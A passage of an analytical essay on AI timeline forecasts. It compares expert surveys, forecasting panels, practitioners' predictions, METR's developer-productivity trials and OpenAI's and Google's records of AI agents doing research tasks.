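| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The task date changed most between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between them, but the sample also changed. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes a rerun of the 2016 survey, with nearly identical questions for authors at the same two machine-learning conferences. The later surveys drew on six publication venues.

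Someone who uses evidence well can't predict which way their next revision will go, because if they could, they would revise now. The researchers' task date has moved earlier all three times, which might mean they react too slowly to progress. It might also be chance, because three random revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time. The occupation date moved later once.

For the latest survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. Reasoning models were brand new in December 2024, so the respondents had seen little of the faster trend that METR and Epoch AI have since measured. The 2042 date is a good record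 of what researchers thought then, but their views may have changed since.

### How the question changes the answer

In the latest survey the task and occupation dates are still 56 years apart, down from 69 in 2023.

The form of the question matters too. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the number of years until a milestone had a given chance of happening, and asked the other half for its chance of happening within a given number of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers before any curve-fitting:

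| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within the longest period asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

Asking for a probability instead of a year moved the date by which the typical respondent gave the task milestone a 50% chance from 2043 to 2063, or from 20 years away to 40. Each half of the sample answered one version of the question.

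The method of combining answers also affects the forecast. If three researchers give a milestone a 1%, 10% and 60% chance of happening by 2040, the average is about 24% but the median is 10%. AI Impacts averages the probabilities, which gives a few very confident people a lot of influence over the early years. Adamczewski takes the median and also pools the task and occupation questions. His combined forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He has little confidence that the median is the better method, and the average is also defensible.

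The headline year also doesn't show how much the researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. These two groups hold incompatible views of AI, and a date halfway between their forecasts represents neither view. Adamczewski also found that the task dates, which are earlier, have received far more publicity than the occupation dates.

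A weaker definition gives much earlier dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. Of the respondents, 22% thought AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% held both views. Either they expect the breakthrough soon or they answered without much thought. The sample is too small to compare with AI Impacts' surveys.

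### Standing panels and forecasting sites

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events). The superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which each group thought 80% likely. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2039. Combining these two probabilities gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI before 2040, based on the experts' forecasts.

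Each panellist has to predict what the other panellists will say as well as what AI will do. The Institute has used this kind of question elsewhere. In an earlier round, it asked what share of the panel would say that the world in 2030 most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the Institute first reported as the probability of that scenario. The two numbers mean different things, because a forecaster could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and that the majority will choose another. The Institute corrected its wording after criticism. One critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), cites an earlier survey on existential risk in which a change of wording moved people's estimates by a factor of 750,000.

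The panel has raised its expectations only a little. The Institute asked the same people in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of panellists stayed within one level of their first answer.

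On Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026, even as AI improved quickly. The question requires one system to pass several particular tests, including a strict test of imitating a human in conversation and the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Companies have little reason to build a system for that combination. The later date may therefore reflect doubts about whether anyone will run the tests, as well as doubts about AI.

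These questions are all about dates or general importance. Far fewer forecasters have considered how much AI will speed up AI research. METR (2025) worked with the Institute on a pilot survey of this question, but it covered only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters.

### Scoring the forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month forecasting tournament on catastrophic risks with 169 forecasters (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Of these, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Enough of the questions have now come due to compare accuracy. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the participating groups, all of which did far better than educated members of the public. However, the individual forecasters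 failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules.

AI progressed faster in competition mathematics than forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%.

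Forecasts made after the recent speed-up began are more useful because the forecasters could take the newer trend into account. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from 421 people, whom the website AI Digest recruited mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were unusually bullish. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores forecasts by superforecasters, experts, company leaders and himself over 18 months. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also checks forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The table combines results from all three with the panel's forecast of METR's 80% time horizon.

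| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
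| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | Panel's median expert | 14% | 33% with GPT-5.2 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Panel's experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

(Revenue here is annualised, which means the current rate multiplied up to a full year.)

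Most of the forecasts that missed underestimated AI progress. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, which the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025. The problem set changes over time, so scores from different editions are not strictly comparable, but both figures are well above 14%.

The panel's time-horizon forecasts are odder, because the median expert expected progress to slow well below even its long-run rate. Experts gave 2030 as the median year in which a model would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time, superforecasters gave 2028, and the public gave 2037. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best measured horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching eight hours would take about 2.4 more doublings. At the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, that is 17 months, or autumn 2027. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview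 then doubled the record before the survey closed.

The AI Digest forecasters got several benchmarks nearly right, so Todd's claim that "almost everyone" was too slow needs some qualification. But they were a self-selected group of AI enthusiasts, and even they underestimated revenue by almost half. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

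Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd reports that researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd himself gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. An AI system appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may take years to check the proof fully.

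Todd thinks company leaders' predictions were only slightly too early. He estimates that what they predicted within six months usually took between six and 18. Some of their predictions were further off. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Elon Musk predicted AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Todd may himself have overestimated how fast revenue would grow, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

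Most forecasters were right that AI would have little visible effect on GDP and employment by now. Todd, for example, expected most of the economy to "continue pretty much as normal for a while". This doesn't help to choose between long and short timelines, because people who held either view made the same prediction.

Todd blames two mistakes for forecasting progress that was too slow. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of benchmark gains in percentage points. Early on an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just doubled a tiny score may be close to a steep rise. His comparison is weakened because he chose which forecasts to highlight, and because several of them concern mathematics and programming,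 which tend to improve together. Five misses on such related questions are much weaker evidence of bad judgement than five on unrelated ones.

### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. A year of benchmark results therefore gave no reason to trust one group's AGI dates over the other's.

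AGI forecasts differ partly because they depend on both how fast benchmark scores will rise and how much high scores matter. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and expects AGI to take several decades. Their important disagreement is about how well benchmarks track progress towards AGI. They could agree on every score for the next three years and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

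Panellists who based their AGI dates partly on expectations of near-term progress should still move those dates earlier if progress came faster than they expected. How much earlier depends on what they got wrong. Take a forecaster in 2026 whose median is 2050. If they were five years behind on the current state of AI, correcting the mistake gives 2045. If they thought progress was half as fast as it is, the remaining 24 years become 12, and the date becomes 2038. The scores so far are consistent with either mistake.

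Revenue is closer to what people who expect slow progress care about, because customers pay for usefulness. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Combined revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025 and beat even the AI Digest group's forecast, which counts against his claim about usefulness. But a product can earn a lot by making workers a little faster, so high revenue does not show that it could replace them.

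### Practitioners who expect a longer wait

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led Tesla's computer vision work for self-driving, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought AI agents lacked too many abilities to work like an employee, the main one being continual learning. A model starts each session almost from scratch, so it doesn't remember what you told it last week as a new colleague would. When he was writing an unusual piece of software, the agents also kept suggesting standard approaches instead of following his.

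His other argument is that each extra "nine" of reliability (going from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) takes about as much work as the last one. He said that his team at Tesla had got through only two or three nines in five years. In a long job with 20 steps, where any mistake ruins the result, 90% reliability per step gives a 12% chance of success, 99% gives 82% and 99.9% gives 98%. A convincing demonstration may therefore come years before a product that works unsupervised.

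Karpathy has since changed his mind about part of this. In January 2026 he wrote that within a few weeks he had gone from doing about 80% of his programming by hand to having agents do about 80% of it. That weakens his complaint about agents as programmers, but it isn't evidence about how long the last nines of reliability will take or whether models can learn on the job.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who left Meta in late 2025 to start his own company, objects to language models as an approach. They generate text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. He argues that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer stays on course 37% of the time and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. He also argues that text contains too little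 about the physical world, and that a system needs an internal model of that world to plan.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that models can't recover from errors. Reasoning models can detect and correct mistakes, so most errors don't ruin the answer. The growth in METR's time horizons is also hard to explain if errors accumulate uncorrected. LeCun's point about the physical world is stronger, but it matters most for definitions of AGI that include physical work. An AI that automates software and mathematics might need much less knowledge of the physical world.

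LeCun has held this view of language models for years, but his dates are not especially late. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and that he and OpenAI's Sam Altman did not really disagree about the timing. LeCun and Karpathy often appear as sceptics, but a decade from when each gave his estimate is around 2035, earlier than the median dates given by AI Impacts' respondents and the Institute's panel.

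### Practitioners who expect acceleration

Anthropic's Dario Amodei bases his forecast on two claims. The first is that AI capabilities have risen steadily with more compute and data for a decade, repeatedly overcoming supposed barriers. The second is that AI now writes much of the code for its successors, so each model speeds up the development of the next.

Amodei's dates have slipped a little. In October 2024 he wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. At Davos in January 2025 he said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027", as Gizmodo reports. A year later he wrote that powerful AI might be as little as one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. His earliest date therefore moved back by about a year in 15 months, roughly as it would if he always predicted powerful AI in a year or two. Old predictions that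 AI was 15 to 25 years away also kept moving back, but Amodei's are much easier to test because the years he named will soon have passed.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a more limited claim in October 2025, saying that AI was not yet improving itself but was already improving parts of the next AI with increasing independence. That same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that superintelligence might be less than a decade away. Models could then handle tasks of around five hours, and he expected better algorithms and more computation per problem to keep extending that length. A year later, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks. Pachocki's trend may well continue, but it started from a lower level in real research than the five-hour figure suggests.

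The two camps disagree mainly about what happens after AI can do most of the programming. Karpathy expects the remaining parts of the job to slow overall progress, and sees AI as a continuation of decades of gradual automation. Amodei expects AI to help remove those obstacles too. Neither man's experience settles the question, because nobody has yet worked in a laboratory where AI does most of the research.

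### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

Staff at the leading companies use new models before anyone else and see internal results that never become public, which gives them an advantage in forecasting the next year or so. This probably partly explains why company leaders did better than superforecasters in Todd's comparison, though they also have some control over whether their predictions come true, since they decide what to train and when to release it. Neither advantage helps much with predicting whether a trend will continue for ten years.

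AI company insiders also have strong incentives to predict rapid progress. Such predictions attract investors and recruits, and many staff own shares. Even honest insiders are a biased sample, because people who think AGI is near are more likely to join a company trying to build it. Amodei's call for a slowdown is some evidence against the idea that he only wants to sell AI, because a slowdown would cost Anthropic money. But a company near the front has less to lose from an industry-wide slowdown than rivals further back.

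Sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company is betting that language models will reach a limit. Academic researchers have less money at stake, but many have never used the newest internal models, and they answered AI Impacts' questions in a long survey that nobody would score for accuracy. Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of what laboratory leaders predict. The recent record suggests moving the panel's near-term forecasts towards those of the leaders.

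Todd found that what the leaders predicted took roughly one to three times as long as they said. At Davos, Amodei predicted that AI would take about two or three years to outperform humans. Applying Todd's factor to his forecast gives 2027 to 2031 for two years, and 2028 to 2034 for three. Todd worked out the factor from predictions about the next few months, and nobody has been able to test it on a claim as large as this one.

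## Evidence from experiments and records of real research work

Amodei and Clark base their forecasts partly on how much AI already helps people at their own company, which is hard for insiders to judge. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which AI slowed programmers down while they believed it was speeding them up. The models in that trial are long out of date, but people may still misjudge their own speed in the same way. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Google have published records of how AI does on the tasks their researchers give it. In these records, AI succeeds much less often than METR's benchmark results would lead us to expect.

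### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers who had moderate experience with AI and had worked on the mature projects in the trial for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which took about two hours on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a popular code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

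The researchers randomly assigned tasks, rather than developers, to be done with or without AI. Each developer therefore worked both ways, so differences in skill between developers could not explain the result. Random assignment also prevented developers from saving the AI for tasks that suited it.

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their completion times by 24%, but it increased them by 19%. Afterward, they still believed AI had cut them by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had also predicted reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively.

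The trial was small, and its confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so AI probably did slow these developers down, but by an uncertain amount. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown, such as project size and how well the developers knew the tools. The developers knew their code very well, which left the AI little to add, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. A newcomer to a small project might have saved time with the same tools.

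The 19% figure is good evidence about the AI of early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. It is very weak evidence about agents that can finish tasks many times longer, but people still cite it to argue that AI doesn't help programmers.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR repeated the trial with late-2025 models. Among developers from the first trial, it estimated that AI cut completion times by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. Among new recruits, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Taken at face value, these results are compatible with AI saving a lot of time or none.

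METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw data suggest. Some developers refused to take part because they expected AI to speed up their work and didn't want to give it up. Others joined but withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

Withholding tasks that AI speeds up can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. Across all ten, AI saves 25% of the time. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, it saves only 8% on the remaining six.

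The other problem is that many developers now run several agents at once. If three two-hour tasks run side by side, timing them separately gives six hours of work, although only two have passed. METR considers the method unreliable for these reasons and is looking for alternatives. So the best trial design available stopped working at about the time AI became useful enough for developers to resist working without it. Their resistance is some evidence that AI helps, though the developers in the first trial also thought it was helping.

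### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

Developers do each task only once, so to judge how much time AI saved, they have to estimate how long the task would have taken without it. Programmers are notoriously bad at such estimates. AI can also make work easier without making it faster. Reading an agent's output while it works takes less effort than writing code, so an hour of it may feel shorter.

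People also use AI for things they would never have done by hand. Suppose an agent builds a chart in ten minutes that would have taken a researcher five hours. If the chart was worth only 20 minutes of the researcher's time, the real gain was ten minutes, even though the agent was 30 times faster. METR estimated time savings from 5,305 records of its own technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and treated the estimates as an upper bound.

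It is unclear how much to discount self-reports. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 divided by 0.80). Anthropic staff have reported a 12-fold speed-up, and dividing that by 1.5 still leaves an eight-fold speed-up. But the error need not stay at 1.5, and it may well grow as agents do more work that nobody would otherwise have done.

According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff a better question, which was what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents are as good as 100 without, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, which is far less than 12 times. The true figure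 could be even lower, because teams duplicate some work and losing 40% of the people may reduce output by less than 40%. The question was also hypothetical, so respondents didn't have to make the trade.

In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). This suggests they value an agent more than one extra colleague of that kind, but it doesn't show how much more.

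### More code, few more releases

Researchers can count what people produce instead of relying on their impressions. A study of 802 developers by He and co-authors found about twice as many pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) with AI. But a pull request can be anything from a corrected typo to a new program. If AI leads people to split their work into smaller changes, the count can double even if they get no more work done.

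MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found up to 180% more coding activity but only 30% more software releases, and no corresponding rise in downloads. People still have to decide what to build, review and test the code, and find users, and writing code faster does little to help with those tasks.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much extra code is worth. A common economic model multiplies the inputs together, each raised to a power that reflects its importance:

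output = code^s × other work^(1−s)

If 2.8 times the code gives 1.3 times the releases while other work stays the same, s is about 0.25. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone more than double each researcher's output. In the simple model above, eight times the code doubles output if s is one third and multiplies it by about 1.7 if s is 0.25. Kwa's estimate is therefore plausible, but it depends on how much of research is coding and assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code.

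Counts of research activity have the same weakness. OpenAI reported in September that experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026, but added that its computing power had also grown a lot, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. By October, each researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May. But agent time is an input to research, like money. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. It pays less than list price for its own models, and spending on this scale shows at most that the company expects it to be worthwhile.

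Some of the benefits are harder to dismiss. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers can also test experimental tools in a day instead of several, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

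### What OpenAI's researchers give to AI

OpenAI published its first success rates on 6 September 2026. It used an AI classifier to review records of researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long each task would take a human, and judge whether the agent succeeded. The rates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over the preceding six months more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

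In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate and allows human help, so a system could qualify while failing most such tasks.

OpenAI's November update used a revised method. Its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to the 46% quoted earlier for October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, OpenAI estimates a rise from 13% to 35%. The rate varied a great deal with the kind of work:

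| Kind of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Broader categories vary less. TechRadar gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, all between August and October.

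OpenAI warned, according to Infobae, that part of the rise since March may have come from changes in what researchers delegate. If half of all tasks were monitoring and half were code for running models, agents would succeed 52% of the time at the rates in the table. If monitoring grew to 70% of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to 63% with the same model. There is some evidence of such a shift. OpenAI found that technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work at which agents do best, were among the uses that grew most between January and August. But researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would push the success rate down. OpenAI hasn't published enough to tell which effect was larger.

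Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better. It is easier to confirm that a training run has started than that an analysis reached the right conclusion, so many of the omitted tasks probably required judgement. TechRadar also reports that agents' work can look finished but contain mistakes that need substantial correction. An AI classifier might miss these mistakes too.

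This extra help has not visibly changed how fast OpenAI's models improve. The company's internal capability index has risen only slightly faster than Epoch AI's index for the whole industry, even though agent use rose 11-fold within a few months. The comparison is a little unfair because a new idea takes months to reach a finished model, so work from autumn 2026 will mostly appear in 2027 models. In September, OpenAI expected overall progress to rise less than its activity figures, since the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

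### Google's assessment

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the frontier model Google announced that October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated, with humans still involved.

OpenAI's records don't contradict this. If the company is mainly waiting for computing power or good ideas, agents can do most of the monitoring of training runs without making the whole process much faster. Google's best model may also be less useful. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi calls it a substantial advance for Google but says it isn't enough to make him switch from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

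Google's finding is an overall judgement rather than a single measurement. Zvi notes that AI companies increasingly run a variety of tests and then judge the results as a whole, which works only if the people judging take safety seriously. Google and OpenAI also had different incentives. Google was assessing whether its model is dangerous, so "no significant acceleration" was the convenient answer, while OpenAI had a reason to find progress because it had publicly promised a research intern by September.

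### Naam's argument

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these records to argue that the best-known forecasts of AI progress are badly wrong. He estimates that agents' success rate drops below 80% when tasks are longer than about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the raw data imply because he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools.

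He compares these with the 80% horizons predicted from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, using the rule that five points correspond to one doubling. The predicted horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times too long, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times too long. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, which would matter much more than a constant gap. At one doubling every four months, a constant 33-fold gap would mean that AI reaches each milestone in real work about 20 months after it does on benchmarks. If the gap keeps widening, the delay grows too, and the benchmark trend stops being a useful guide to when AI can take over research.

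It is hard to dispute his basic point that agents that fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks can't be reliable at nine-hour ones. But the size of the gap depends on several choices.

### How large is the gap?

A "two-hour task" may mean different things in the two sets of data. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the project. Someone who knows the field can be much faster, and Naam accepts that the difference may be as much as tenfold. If a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes would take one of METR's programmers 160, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold, and Google's to about fourfold. Naam correctly replies that the gaps are more than tenfold, but this adjustment alone could remove most of them. However, tenfold is the top of the range, and it applies fully only if OpenAI's classifier estimated how long one of its own researchers would take.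 OpenAI describes its measure simply as the time a human would take.

The tasks also differ. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite right answer, while researchers often give agents a vague request and clarify it later. Researchers may also do quick, easy jobs themselves, which would leave agents with work that is harder than its length suggests. But researchers who know what agents are bad at will avoid giving them those tasks, which makes the agents look better.

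Naam's adjustment for impossible tasks matters a lot because he chose an 80% success rate. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes on properly specified tasks, but 15% of requests fail whatever it does, perhaps because a tool is broken. To reach 80% overall, the agent must succeed on 94% of the remaining requests. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, it can do that only for tasks of 7.5 minutes or less. The impossible requests cut its 80% horizon by 75%, but its 50% horizon by only 30%. Naam says that uncertainty about his adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much, and no reasonable adjustment would remove a 33-fold gap by itself. But combined with a fivefold or tenfold correction for expertise, the adjustment could make the gap quite small.

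Horizons of 9 and 16 minutes also fall in a range where minutes measure difficulty poorly. Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that tasks which take people longer are steadily harder for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, the time a task takes people is almost unrelated to how hard it is for AI. Above that range, difficulty rises again. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. If the same holds for research tasks at OpenAI, an agent with a 16-minute horizon is barely worse than one with a 30-minute horizon, and measuring from 30 minutes would cut Naam's 33-fold gap to about 18-fold. The difference between the OpenAI and Google horizons would also be almost meaningless.

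The benchmark figures in this comparison are also uncertain. Naam's figure of about nine hours is an extrapolation from index scores. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is four hours, for an older model. The systematic timing errors that ErnestScribbler considered could also shift METR's horizons in either direction.

Most of these corrections reduce the gap, and their effects multiply. A remaining gap of three- to tenfold seems plausible, which would mean a delay of about six to 13 months at a doubling time of four months. This range is a judgement, because nobody has given the same tasks to METR's programmers, OpenAI's researchers and the agents.

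### Is the gap growing?

Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. As a rough check, the table fits METR's logistic curve to the two success rates OpenAI published for March and the two for October, treating two-to-four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours long and four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7.

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Months per doubling |
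|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 18 |

The October result for 80% agrees with Naam's 16 minutes, but partly by luck, because he adjusted the data and this calculation uses unadjusted data. The table supports his claim that the horizon grew slowly at 80%. But at 50%, it doubled in about five months, which is close to METR's recent benchmark trend and faster than its long-run trend.

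The two rows differ because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. That makes the fitted curve shallower, so the 80% horizon hardly moves even though agents got better at everything OpenAI reported. The 80% horizon is also extremely sensitive to small changes in the success rates. An October success rate of 33% instead of 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks would have raised it to 24 minutes, with a doubling time of seven and a half months. The 50% horizon would barely change, because it lies close to the task lengths for which OpenAI gave success rates.

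Extending each row to 2,000 hours, a year of full-time work, gives a date near the end of 2030 at 50% success and around 2046 at 80%. Both dates are weak forecasts because they come from the same four percentages over seven months, with a changing mix of tasks. At 50%, the evidence so far still fits a roughly constant gap better than a rapidly growing one. Naam could still be right about work that requires high reliability. OpenAI could settle this by publishing monthly success rates for short tasks.

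### Ideas and judgement

Even perfect success on delegated tasks would leave open who decides what to delegate. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what its agents wrote between January and August. (This understates its importance, since a decision that shapes a year's work can fit in one sentence.)

The researchers OpenAI interviewed attributed all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, the researchers who worked on the first and largest stage of training said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

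These are a few people's recollections, and it's hard to tell who came up with an idea in a long conversation, but the change within one model generation is still interesting. Some of the researchers told OpenAI that agents lack research taste and produce poor work that needs close checking before anyone tries it at scale. One researcher thought people were still better at choosing ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

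In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research questions instead of separate tasks. They took the questions from two machine-learning papers that were still unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers from them. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the two studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

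Two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate. The original authors were well placed to spot weak research, but they had already worked out their own answers and may have judged a different approach too harshly. Both models are also older than GPT-6 Astra. But the agents failed in the way OpenAI's researchers describe. They completed the engineering without producing research that experts would accept, so a benchmark that only checked whether the code ran would have passed them.

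## Theory: how far help from AI can speed up AI research

OpenAI's huge increase in agent use has not visibly changed how fast its models improve, which would not surprise economists. When research needs several inputs, a large increase in only one of them produces a much smaller increase in results. Economic models also show when help from AI would become self-reinforcing, so that progress kept speeding up without more people or chips.

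### Labour and experiments

Ryan Greenblatt combines the two inputs to software progress, research labour and experiment compute, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

s = l^0.55 × c^0.45

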